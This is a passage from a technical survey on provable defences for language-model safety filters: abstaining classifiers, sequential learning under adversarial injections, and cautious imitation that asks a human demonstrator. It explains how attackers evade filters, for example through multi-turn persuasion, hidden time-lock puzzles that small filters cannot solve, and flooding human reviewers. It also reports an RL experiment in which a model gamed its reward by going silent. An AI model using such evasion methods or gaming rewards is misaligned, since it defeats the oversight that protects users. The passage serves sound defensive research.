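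In multi-turn persuasion, the attacker spreads the request over several messages and bases each one on the model's last reply. A set of edits to a single prompt doesn't describe this attack, and no single message needs to contain a harmful request. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite earlier work in which manipulation over several turns raised attack success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

Larger edit sets would require more test requests, but the statistics would still be possible. If an attacker could add any 200 tokens, the margin for a string shared by all requests would rise from 10 to 32 points with 10,000 test requests, and 100,000 requests would bring it back to 10. It is harder to define a set that contains every way of asking for the same thing. Deciding whether a prompt belongs to that set requires judging what is being requested, and safety filters already get that judgment wrong.

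Token counts also define harm poorly, even when edits are short. Chen and colleagues point out that a 20-token suffix can make a dangerous request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. If the edit set is defined by length, the filter must still flag the resulting prompt.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes a defense that votes over rewrites that preserve a prompt's meaning, instead of over copies with random characters. In tests with three language models and three attacks, it balanced robustness and usefulness better than the other defenses compared. But a certificate like Chen and colleagues' requires known probabilities for the random changes, both with and without the attack. When a language model writes the paraphrases, an attacker's wording can influence them, and nobody has bounded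 that influence.

An analyst could avoid defining meaning by letting the attacker replace a request with any prompt. Montasser and colleagues consider this extreme case and find that learning becomes trivial because the best possible rule gives every input the same label, which for a safety filter means blocking every prompt or none.

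## Refusing prompts unlike the training data

That problem arises only because the filter must label every prompt. A filter that may abstain, by declining to answer or passing the case to a person, can have useful guarantees even when an attacker can submit any input. Most of the theory covers classifiers with two labels, so it applies more directly to safety filters than to the text a chatbot writes.

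### Learning an interval

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the problem and the remedy with an interval on the number line. A number's correct label is "positive" if it is inside the interval and "negative" otherwise. The learner has to find the interval from labeled examples.

Suppose the training data include positives at 3 and 5, and the nearest negatives are at 2 and 7. The interval must contain everything from 3 to 5 and exclude 2 and 7, but the data don't determine the labels between 2 and 3 or between 5 and 7. A classifier that must always answer has to guess in those gaps, and an attacker who knows the true interval can send only numbers on which the guess is wrong. More training data narrow the gaps but never close them, so the error rate on the attacker's inputs can stay at 100%.

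A classifier that abstains in the two gaps between the outermost positive examples and the nearest negative ones makes no errors on any input, and it refuses few ordinary inputs. A new ordinary number falls in a gap only if adding it to the training set would make it one of the four examples at the gaps' edges. Each of the n+1 numbers (the n training examples and the new one) is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance is at most 4/(n+1), or about 0.04% with 10,000 training examples.

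Abstaining wherever the data leave the label open can also fail, because the classifier may refuse nearly every input. If ordinary inputs rarely fall inside the interval, every training example may be negative, and the interval could then lie in any gap between neighboring examples. Kalai and Kanade point out that a classifier can end up refusing nearly everything even when nobody has tampered with the test inputs. Answering "negative" everywhere fails too, because the attacker can choose every test input from inside the interval.

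The solution is to look at the test inputs as a group before answering any of them. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, all negative, and 10,000 test inputs. The classifier refuses all the test inputs in any gap that holds more than 100 of them, and answers "negative" to the rest. The true interval contains no training example, so it fits inside one gap, and the classifier makes at most 100 errors. An attacker can put enough inputs in a gap to make the classifier refuse the ordinary inputs there too. But 10,000 inputs can push fewer than 100 of the 10,001 gaps over the limit, and a gap usually holds only a few ordinary inputs.

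### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to every class of rules with a finite VC dimension d. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on n labeled examples.
2. Collect a batch of n unlabeled test inputs.
3. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
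4. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, refuse every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 3. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with h.

In the interval example with only negative training data, h labels every point negative. Each rival labels points positive only in an interval inside one gap between training points. The algorithm refuses the gaps that contain many test points, one gap at a time.

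The attacker moves between steps 1 and 2. First, n ordinary test inputs are drawn. The attacker, who knows the training data, h, the correct rule and the algorithm, then replaces any number of them with any inputs. The learner moves after the attacker by choosing which inputs to refuse, whereas under an ordinary certificate the attacker moves last.

The error guarantee relies on the assumption that the correct rule belongs to the class (realizability). The correct rule agrees with h on the training data, so it is always among the rules the algorithm compares with h. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with h on every input h got wrong, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The error rate on the batch is therefore at most ε, whatever the attacker sent.

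Limiting wrongful refusals takes a statistical argument. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a small number of rules describes the whole refused region. That region contains none of the n training examples. The ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the region is unlikely to contain many of them either. With probability at least 1−δ,

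share of ordinary inputs refused ≤ (2d · log₂(2n)/ε + log₂(1/δ)) / n

A smaller ε means fewer errors and more refusals. Balancing them limits each to

√(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

For intervals, d is 2, so with a million training examples, a million test inputs and δ = 5%, errors and wrongful refusals are each at most about 0.9%. The density ratio does not appear in the formula, so the limit holds even if the attacker's inputs have probability zero under the training distribution.

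The limit shrinks like √(d/n), while ordinary learning without an attacker achieves roughly d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, where no learner with n training examples and m test inputs can guarantee a total of errors and wrongful refusals below a constant times √(d/min(m, n)). Guaranteeing a total of ε therefore requires on the order of d/ε² training examples and as many test inputs.

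These limits apply only to refusals of ordinary inputs. The algorithm may refuse any number of the attacker's inputs, and in some cases it should refuse all of them. If ordinary usage changes from the training distribution P to a new distribution Q, the refusal rate may rise by up to the total variation distance between P and Q. Goldwasser and colleagues use the term PQ learning for learning in this setting, where the test inputs are drawn at random from any Q.

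### The handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on handwritten letters. The training set had 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters, and the two classifiers they trained misclassified 3.6% and 1.3% of ordinary images. Half of the 48,000 test images were ordinary. The other half were copies of eight misclassified images, one for each letter, with a tiny change to a single pixel in each copy.

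For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain. On ordinary letters, it refused 21% and had an error rate of 0.02%. On the test set with the repeated images, its error rate was 76.78%. Its error rate was only 0.81% under a natural change, in which capital letters replaced the copies.

The simplified algorithm trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and refused images that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on both test sets and refused few ordinary letters. This is encouraging, but thousands of nearly identical images are easy to spot, and an attacker who varied the inputs would be a harder test.

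### Why the inputs must arrive together

Rejectron needs a batch of test inputs because a single input in a gap is not suspicious, but many inputs in the same gap are. Suppose a learner in the interval example had only negative training data and had to decide what to refuse before seeing any test inputs. If it refused every input that fell in a gap, it would refuse nearly all ordinary inputs. If it left most gaps open, an attacker could send every input to the gap that contains the interval.

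Some services can collect inputs and process them in batches. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a detector of offensive images once a day and passing the images it refuses to inspectors. A chatbot usually answers within seconds, so a nightly review of its prompts could uncover an attack only after the attacker had received the answers.

Kalai and Kanade keep the batch but change how they count. An error costs 1 and each refusal costs a fixed price α, whoever sent the input. Their algorithm chooses refusals to minimize the highest cost that any rule consistent with the training data could cause. With probability at least 1−δ,

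average cost ≤ α · (share of inputs altered) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

The last term shrinks like d/n rather than at the slower rate √(d/n). For intervals, it is about 0.00009 when n is a million. But a limit on total loss can still allow many errors. If an attacker alters 10% of the inputs and α is 0.1, the limit is about 0.01, which allows errors on 1% of all inputs, or a tenth of the altered ones. Lowering α to 0.001 reduces the possible error rate to 0.02%, but lets the algorithm refuse up to 19% of inputs, nearly half of them ordinary.

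### Answering one input at a time

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, consider inputs that arrive one at a time rather than in a batch. In each of T rounds, an attacker decides whether to inject an input. If the attacker doesn't, the learner receives an ordinary input drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner answers or abstains without knowing where the input came from, and then sees the correct label.

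A wrong answer always counts as a mistake. An abstention counts against the learner only if the input was ordinary, so the attacker can inject any number of inputs without automatically raising the learner's error. The attacker can adapt to everything that has happened so far but must decide whether to inject an input before seeing the ordinary one it would replace. All labels, including those of injected inputs, follow one fixed rule in the class.

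Suppose a rule labels numbers "positive" above an unknown threshold. If the learner has to answer every time, an attacker can cause mistakes indefinitely by picking numbers from the range where the label is still open. A learner that abstains in that range makes no mistakes. Among n ordinary inputs, only the two nearest the threshold could have fallen in the range left open by the others, so the expected number of wrongful refusals over T rounds grows like 2 · ln T, which is fewer than 30 for a million rounds.

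For intervals and many other classes, this cautious learner refuses too often. Goel and colleagues instead let the learner risk a mistake when it would learn a lot from being wrong. They measure the remaining uncertainty as the probability that the rules still consistent with the data can label k fresh ordinary inputs in every possible way. For each new input, the learner calculates how much uncertainty would remain under each label. If both labels would leave it high, the learner abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label that would leave more uncertainty. If that answer is wrong, the correct label cuts the uncertainty by a fixed factor, which can happen only a limited number of times.

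This works for every class with a finite VC dimension, with at most d² · log T mistakes and 6d wrongful refusals on average. But the calculation requires knowing the distribution of ordinary inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve the result by combining the measures for all k into one sum. For any positive β that the learner chooses,

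mistakes ≤ d · ln(1+β) / ln(4/3)

expected wrongful refusals ≤ 2T/β

With d = 10, T = one million rounds and β = T, there are at most 480 mistakes and an average of two wrongful refusals. Setting β to 100 lowers the limit on mistakes to 160 but allows 20,000 wrongful refusals. The limit on mistakes holds with certainty. An attacker gains little from repeating a successful input, because the learner has already received its correct label.

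### When nobody knows what is ordinary

A deployer rarely knows the exact distribution of ordinary prompts, and past traffic may already include attacks. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that when this distribution is unknown, the expected total of mistakes and wrongful refusals is at least on the order of √T for some classes, even some with a VC dimension of 1.

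The proof divides the rounds into blocks, each with its own distribution of inputs. A million rounds, for example, would make about a thousand blocks of a thousand rounds. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary and the attacker injects all the others, but the learner can't tell which is which. In every block, an answer has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong until a rare positive example appears. An abstention has about the same chance of being a wrongful refusal. Whichever the learner chooses, it therefore makes about a thousandth of a mistake per round on average, or on the order of a thousand mistakes in total.

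*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee in this setting for all classes with a finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues then reached the best possible rate, √(dT) for VC dimension d and T rounds, by tracking sets of past inputs whose labels the rest of the data do not determine. For d = 10 and a million rounds, their formula allows about 21,500 mistakes at the setting that balances mistakes against refusals, compared with 480 when the learner knows the distribution.

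| Work | Distribution of ordinary inputs | Attacker | Classes covered | Mistakes | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | known | adaptive | VC dimension d | d² · log T | 6d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | known | adaptive | VC dimension d | order d · log T | 2 |
| Goel and colleagues | unknown | adaptive | VC dimension 1 | order √(T · log T) | order √(T · log T) |
| Yu and Blanchard | unknown | fixed in advance | VC dimension d | order T^(3/4) | order d² · T^(3/4), times logarithms |
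| Blanchard and colleagues | unknown | fixed in advance | VC dimension d | order √(dT) | order √(dT) |

An attacker who is "fixed in advance" chooses all injected inputs before the first round. This assumption excludes anyone who adjusts a jailbreak after seeing a reply. When attackers can adapt and the distribution is unknown, Blanchard and colleagues have guarantees only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers, which separate the labels with a straight line or its equivalent in p dimensions. For linear classifiers, the limit on wrongful refusals includes a factor of p⁵, which is already 10 billion at 100 dimensions.

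### What carries over to language models

A safety filter could use these methods to decide which prompts to block, which to allow and which to send to a person. With the small adaptors that Lamb and colleagues built for safety judges, the limits on errors and wrongful refusals seem almost manageable. An 80-bit description can specify at most 2⁸⁰ rules, and labeling m inputs in every possible way takes 2^m rules, so the VC dimension d is at most 80. With 300,567 training examples (the size of the BeaverTails benchmark) and as many test prompts, the balanced Rejectron formula limits errors and wrongful refusals to about 10% each.

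That calculation assumes one of the judges is always right, but none is. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyze the case in which the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to η on both ordinary and attacker-chosen inputs. No learner can then guarantee that errors and wrongful refusals both stay below √(η/8). The certified judges mislabeled at least 16% of BeaverTails. If 16% were the best possible error rate, this lower bound would be about 14%, however much data the deployer collected. Even with η at 2%, it would be 5%.

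The sample size alone makes this impractical for larger models. If d were about equal to the number of parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, a total of 1% would require about 80 trillion labeled prompts and a batch of equally many test prompts. In each of up to 1/ε rounds, Rejectron also has to find the rival with the fewest errors on a constructed dataset, and training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find it. If the search missed the correct rule, the algorithm could stop while h was still wrong on many of the attacker's inputs.

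Free-form text creates a different difficulty, because two good language models seldom write exactly the same answer. Refusing every prompt on which they disagreed would mean refusing nearly everything. Someone would have to define which differences matter, for example by reducing each response to "complies" or "refuses".

People also disagree about which responses are acceptable, as the Egida labelers often did. The theorems require the same correct rule in training and in use, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that a change in the law would violate this requirement. The sequential methods also need the correct label after each answer. Blanchard and colleagues have versions that don't need the label after abstaining, but a chatbot usually gets no reliable label even for the prompts it answers.

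Refusing an injected input does not count as an error in the theorem, which suits a service that can simply decline to answer. Yu and Blanchard mention that abstention can also be used to refer cases to human reviewers, for example in medical diagnosis and autonomous driving. If a safety filter passed doubtful prompts to people, an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers with a million strange prompts, and none of these abstentions would count as errors. Refusing unfamiliar prompts may also disproportionately affect people whose language or concerns are rare in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using abstention as a substitute for collecting representative data.

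### A limit on fast prompt filters

A filter may lack the computing time to recognize a harmful prompt, even with unlimited data and agreed definitions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this under the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel.

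Take any source G of innocent prompts that is sufficiently varied. The theorem then shows that there are a language model M and a source G′ of adversarial prompts, which takes about as long to run as G, such that:

- prompts from G′ can make M produce harmful output;
- no filter that runs much faster than M can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G.

In the proof, each adversarial prompt contains a hidden puzzle that M has time to solve but the filter does not. A fast filter that passes 99% of the innocent prompts must therefore pass about 99% of the adversarial ones. Abstaining doesn't help, because the filter would have to refuse both kinds of prompt at nearly the same rate. The innocent prompts must be varied enough that a prompt with a hidden puzzle can resemble them, which would be impossible with a fixed list of 100 prompts.

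The theorem shows that some models defeat every fast filter, but not that any deployed model does. M was built artificially to find puzzles and act on their contents. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter should work for any model it protects, and that flaws which once looked contrived have led to real attacks in cryptography. This reply is fair for a regulator who must certify a filter for unknown models, but weaker for a developer who knows how a model was trained and can check whether it is able to find such puzzles and act on them.

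The gap in computing power between the filter and the model is realistic. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the published version, notes that Meta's filter model Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models it might protect. Developers keep filters small because large ones add delay and cost.

The theorem is consistent with Rejectron's guarantee, even though that guarantee holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. Rejectron assumes that the correct rule belongs to a class that the learner can search and apply. In the construction of Ball and colleagues, the correct rule has to determine what M will do with a prompt, which requires solving the puzzle, so no class of fast rules contains it. A class that includes slower rules may satisfy the assumption, but the resulting filter would need about as much computing time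 as M. Batching prompts doesn't change this, because a fast filter could not tell a batch of independently generated adversarial prompts from a batch of innocent ones.

Checking the response instead of the prompt avoids this theorem, because M has to solve the puzzle before it can answer. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit for output filters, even those that run for longer than the model. It applies when a response's harm is hard to recognize, as with a business plan whose damage nobody can foresee from the text. The VALID filter's limits on listed forbidden strings still hold, but nobody could list these harmful responses in advance because they look just like permitted ones, so the filter would release them.

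The prompt theorem doesn't cover filters that have about as much computing time as the model, or filters that can examine its internal workings. Ball and colleagues argue that auditors should have access to a model's weights. Such access removes one obstacle but doesn't guarantee success. In Christiano and colleagues' backdoor game, the defender receives the entire function but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, still can't efficiently detect every trigger.

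Ball and colleagues also doubt the value of a filter as powerful as the model, since a developer who could trust such a filter might use it in place of the model. This seems too pessimistic. A model can be good at recognizing dangerous requests without being good at the work users want done, and a filter of equal size would only roughly double the computation. That may be acceptable for a service where one harmful answer could be catastrophic, though nobody has proved that a filter of that size would catch every harmful prompt.

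## Learning from feedback on prompts chosen by an adversary

The sequential learners in the previous section could handle injected inputs because they saw the correct label after each round. The same kind of feedback gives a guarantee for log loss, which applies to free text as well as labels. The guarantee doesn't assume any distribution of prompts, so it holds even if an adversary who has studied the model writes every one of them.

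Each round has three steps:

1. The adversary sends a prompt.
2. The model assigns probabilities to the possible responses, samples one and sends it.
3. A trusted demonstrator reveals their own response to the prompt, and the model learns from it.

The demonstrator could be a trained employee who writes the reply that the model should have given.

### A bound for every sequence of prompts

A Bayesian mixture starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator responds. Each hypothesis h assigns probabilities to the possible responses to any prompt. It also has a prior weight w(h), and the weights add up to 1. The mixture's prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. After each round, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis assigned to the demonstrator's response, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again.

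Now multiply together the probabilities that the mixture gave to the demonstrator's responses in all T rounds. The rescaling cancels, which leaves

mixture's probability of all T responses = the sum over h of w(h) · (h's probability of all T responses)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking minus the logarithm gives, for every hypothesis h,

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of h + ln(1/w(h))

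This inequality limits the mixture's regret, which is its total log loss minus that of the best hypothesis. The proof involves no sampling and no failure probability δ. Both sides of the inequality are computed on the same prompts, so it holds no matter who chose them or why. If the best hypothesis takes L bits to describe and has weight 2^(−L), the regret is at most L · ln 2, the same quantity that appears in the compression bound. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

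Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights, and one always refuses a certain kind of request while the other always complies. If the demonstrator refuses, the mixture's log loss in the first round is ln 2, because it gave refusal a probability of one half. The hypothesis that complies then has weight zero, and the mixture predicts perfectly in every later round. Its total regret is therefore ln 2, which is exactly ln(1/w) for w = 1/2.

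### How many forbidden responses the bound allows

Under realizability, the demonstrator's true behavior is one of the hypotheses, with some prior weight w. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, note that the expected regret is then the expected sum of the KL divergences from the demonstrator to the learner, one for each prompt. Each divergence is the excess log loss at that prompt, which is at least the model's probability of giving a response that the demonstrator would never give. Adding up over all the prompts gives

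expected number of responses the demonstrator would never give ≤ ln(1/w)

For w = 2^(−1000), the limit is about 693, no matter how many prompts the adversary sends. By Markov's inequality, the chance of 7,000 or more such responses is at most 10%.

A 1,000-bit description is 125 bytes, which is tiny for a language model. The limit would be about 55 for the 80-bit adaptors that Lamb and colleagues built for safety judges, and 9.7 billion for a model with 7 billion weights of 2 bits each.

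The bound limits the total number of forbidden responses, but not the probability of one in any particular round. Suppose that hypotheses with 99% of the prior weight agree with the demonstrator on every prompt except one, where they always give a forbidden response. After a million other prompts, these hypotheses still have at least 99% of the weight, because they match the demonstrator on all of those prompts. When the adversary finally sends the exceptional prompt, the mixture gives the forbidden response with probability at least 99%. It then learns from the demonstrator's answer and doesn't repeat the mistake, but if the response was a working recipe for a weapon, learning from it doesn't undo the harm, and any one of the 693 responses could be that harmful.

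### The best possible total

In *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024), Liu, Attias and Roy worked out the exact minimax regret, which is the regret when both the learner and the adversary play as well as possible. The adversary chooses both the prompts and the responses revealed after each round, so the result doesn't require realizability.

The answer uses the Shtarkov sum. In the simplest case, there are no prompts, only a sequence of responses to predict. For each possible sequence, we take the highest probability that any hypothesis gives it, and the sum is the total of these probabilities. With one hypothesis, the sum is 1. With two hypotheses that never produce the same sequence, it is 2, and with two nearly identical hypotheses, it is barely above 1. The sum measures the number of distinguishable hypotheses, and its logarithm is the minimax regret.

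With prompts, the adversary can choose each one in light of the responses so far. A complete plan for doing this is a tree, with one branch for each possible response at every step. The contextual Shtarkov sum pairs each sequence of responses with the prompts along its own branch. Theorem 3.2 of Liu and colleagues is

minimax regret = the highest value, over all trees, of ln(sum over response sequences of the highest probability that any hypothesis gives the sequence on its branch)

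An adversary who adapts the prompts to earlier answers can cause much more regret than one who fixes them in advance. Suppose every prompt has a severity score between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator refuses whenever the score is at or above an unknown threshold. If the adversary must fix 20 different scores in advance, only 21 patterns of refusal are possible, one for each position of the threshold among the scores. The sum is 21, and the regret is ln 21, or 3.0 nats. An adversary who adapts can always pick the middle of the range where the threshold might still lie. All 2²⁰ patterns are then possible, and the regret is 13.9 nats, which is no better than giving each answer probability 1/2.

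As with the thresholds in the previous section, this can continue for as long as the range can be halved. With 2^1000 equally spaced thresholds, the halving stops after 1,000 rounds. If the true threshold is equally likely to be any of them, every learner gives an average of 500 responses that the demonstrator would never give, some of which are needless refusals. The limit of 693 is therefore not far from the best possible for a class of that size.

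For any finite class, Liu and colleagues show that the minimax regret is at most the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. A mixture with equal weights achieves this. For an infinite class with two possible responses, they replace the hypotheses with a finite set that approximates them to within a precision α on every branch, and prove

minimax regret ≤ T · ln(1 + 2α) + ln(size of the approximating set)

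With a million rounds and α equal to one in a million, the first term is only 2 nats. The second term may be much larger, and for some classes it grows without limit as α shrinks.

*On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (2025) points out that, when there are two possible responses, the minimax regret is the same whether the adversary sees the model's probabilities or only the revealed responses.

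Capping the density ratio helps with some infinite classes. Liu and Roy let the adversary choose a new distribution of prompts in every round, as long as its density ratio to a fixed distribution, which the learner doesn't know, never exceeds C. For classes with a suitable dimension d, regret over T prompts then grows like √(d · C · T), apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 10, C = 1,000 and a million prompts, that is about 100,000 nats, or 0.1 per prompt. They also prove that for some classes, the lowest achievable regret is higher when the learner doesn't know the fixed distribution. As with other bounds of this kind, a deployer who accepts free text has no reason to assume that C is small.

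### An imitator that asks when in doubt

A mixture acts on its average prediction even when its hypotheses disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that asks the demonstrator instead. In each round, it works as follows:

1. Rank the hypotheses by their current weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
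2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, let the demonstrator choose the action.

Here α is a small number fixed in advance, and the learner updates its weights only when the demonstrator acts. Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives refusing a probability of 70%, offering general safety advice 30% and complying 0%. The other gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. The imitator refuses with probability 60%, offers advice with probability 20%, never complies on its own, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time.

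If the demonstrator's true policy is among the kept hypotheses, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. An action that the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero in that round, whatever the prompt. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues limits the chance that the true policy ever drops out:

probability that the true policy is kept in every round ≥ 1 − α/w

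The true policy can drop out only if its weight falls below α, that is, if the reciprocal of its weight rises above 1/α. When the demonstrator's responses come from that policy, the reciprocal doesn't grow on average. It starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w.

With α set to w/1,000, there is a 99.9% chance that the imitator never gives a response that the demonstrator would never give. This is far better than the mixture's limit of 693, but the imitator may have to ask a great many questions. Theorem 1 limits them through the sum of the cubes of θ over all rounds:

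expected sum of θ³ ≤ s, where s = A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

and A is the number of possible actions. The sum covers infinitely many rounds, so θ must eventually become small. But α has to be below w, which makes s grow like the fourth power of 1/w. For w = 2^(−1000) and α = w/20, s is above 10¹²⁰⁹. The theorem then allows the imitator to ask about every prompt for longer than any service could run. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

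For language models, it also matters whether an action is a whole response or a single token. If it is a whole response, θ will stay close to 1 when the hypotheses predict different wordings. If it is a single token, the imitator may need the demonstrator's help in the middle of a sentence. Even with θ at 1% per token, the imitator has an 87% chance of needing help at least once in a 200-token response.

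Taking the lowest probability is especially useful when another process, such as reinforcement learning, searches through the model's outputs. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an ordinary Bayesian imitator in an unfamiliar situation must give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it can't yet rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely. In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. They limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score. They prove that a KL limit relative to the cautious imitator, which takes the lowest probability, would be at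 least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator.

### A toy run and what the theorem says about it

For undesirable events that are unlikely but possible under the demonstrator, Cohen and colleagues compare what happens under the imitator with what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Theorem 5, unlike Theorems 1 and 2, requires fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator may react to who chose the earlier actions. An attacker would violate this condition by noticing that human replies take longer and saving the worst prompts for when the model seems to be answering alone.

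Let p be the probability that an event happens within t rounds when the demonstrator always acts, and let z be one third of the cube root of t²s/p. Then the probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true policy remains among the kept hypotheses, is at most

t²s / (3 · ln z − 3 · ln ln(1 + z))³

As p approaches zero, this limit does too, but extremely slowly. It shrinks only like the inverse cube of ln(1/p).

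They also tested the imitator in a small simulation. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether a restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹² (531,441) possible policies, and the imitator starts by weighting them equally. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own.

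In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps involve a request, so the agent handled about 4% of the requests.

For this simulation, A = 17, α = 10⁻¹⁴, w = 3⁻¹² and t = 32,768. These values make s about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ and t²s about 2.3 × 10⁵⁹. The cube root of t²s is about 6 × 10¹⁹, so the limit falls below 1 only when ln(1/p) is roughly that large. Theorem 5 therefore rules nothing out unless p, the agent's own probability of losing a client, is below about exp(−6 × 10¹⁹).

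A cruder argument gives a much better bound here. While the true policy is kept, the imitator's total probability for any action, including the times it asks, is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. Since θ can't exceed 1, any event becomes at most 2^t times more likely over t rounds. For t = 32,768, the resulting bound on the event's probability, 2^t p, falls below 1 when p is under 2^(−32,768), or about exp(−22,700). If the values of θ added up to 487 in every history, the factor would be at most e⁴⁸⁷, which is still about 10²¹¹. The proof can't use the average number of questions this way, because the imitator may ask far more often in the rare histories where the bad event happens.

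The observed behavior is therefore far better than Theorem 5 guarantees. But with no losses in 20 runs, the chance of losing a client in a run could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The requests also arrived at random, so the simulation didn't test the imitator against an adversary.

Theorem 2 is much more useful for strict rules, such as a safety rule that the demonstrator never breaks. In the simulation, α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so if the agent always chooses a Michelin-starred restaurant for some client, the chance that the imitator ever does otherwise is at most about five in a billion, however long it runs.

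### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study online learning when one mistake may be irreparable. The learner's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. The learner can ask a mentor what to do, and its regret is the mentor's score minus its own.

The first result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the inputs are random and the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that a question about one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, for example, the learner has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. A wrong guess may add only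 a 1-in-40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, but these chances accumulate until the probability of avoiding catastrophe is below one in 50,000.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 2. With 10,000 independent sections there are 2^10,000 possible mentors, so the true one has a tiny prior weight. A cautious imitator would stay safe by asking far more questions.

Plaut and colleagues' positive result relies on a condition called local generalization. If the mentor's action is safe for one input, using it for a nearby input raises the risk by at most a constant times the distance between them. Their learner follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help whenever an input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the learner is about to take. If the mentor's policy also comes from a class that is learnable online, the total regret and the share of rounds in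 which the learner asks for help both approach zero.

The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions used to describe an input. The number of questions grows like T to the power (4n+1)/(4n+2), where T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, this factor is 100,000 for n = 1 and about 966,000 for n = 100, so in the second case the learner may ask about nearly every input. Numerical representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions or more.

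Local generalization is also a strong assumption for prompts. Changing "how do I avoid mixing these chemicals" to "how do I mix these chemicals" is a small edit, but the two prompts may require opposite responses. An attacker would look for such pairs. The assumption could still hold if the representation placed the two prompts far apart, but someone would have to show that it does this for every such pair an attacker might write.

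*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where an action can permanently change which situations the learner faces later. It proves that the learner's average reward per round approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer, even with infinitely many possible situations. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finitely many. The result still requires local generalization.

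### When no hypothesis is exactly right

The regret bound for a mixture holds even if every hypothesis is wrong, but the limit of 693 doesn't. Let h be any hypothesis with prior weight w. The mixture's expected total excess is then at most

ln(1/w) + the expected sum of the KL divergences from the demonstrator to h, over the prompts sent

If prompts were random draws, a small average divergence would keep the second term small per prompt, but an adversary can find a prompt where h is badly wrong and send it repeatedly. If the divergence there is 5 nats and no other hypothesis does better, a million copies of the prompt add 5 million nats to the limit. Realizability therefore has to hold at least approximately on the prompts that attackers choose. As in the compression bounds, mixing in a little uniform probability keeps the divergence finite.

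Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that exact realizability is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They suggest that if the best approximation to the demonstrator rarely causes a bad event, the imitator might rarely cause it too, but they don't prove this. Their imitator also needs α to be below w, and they have no general method for estimating w.

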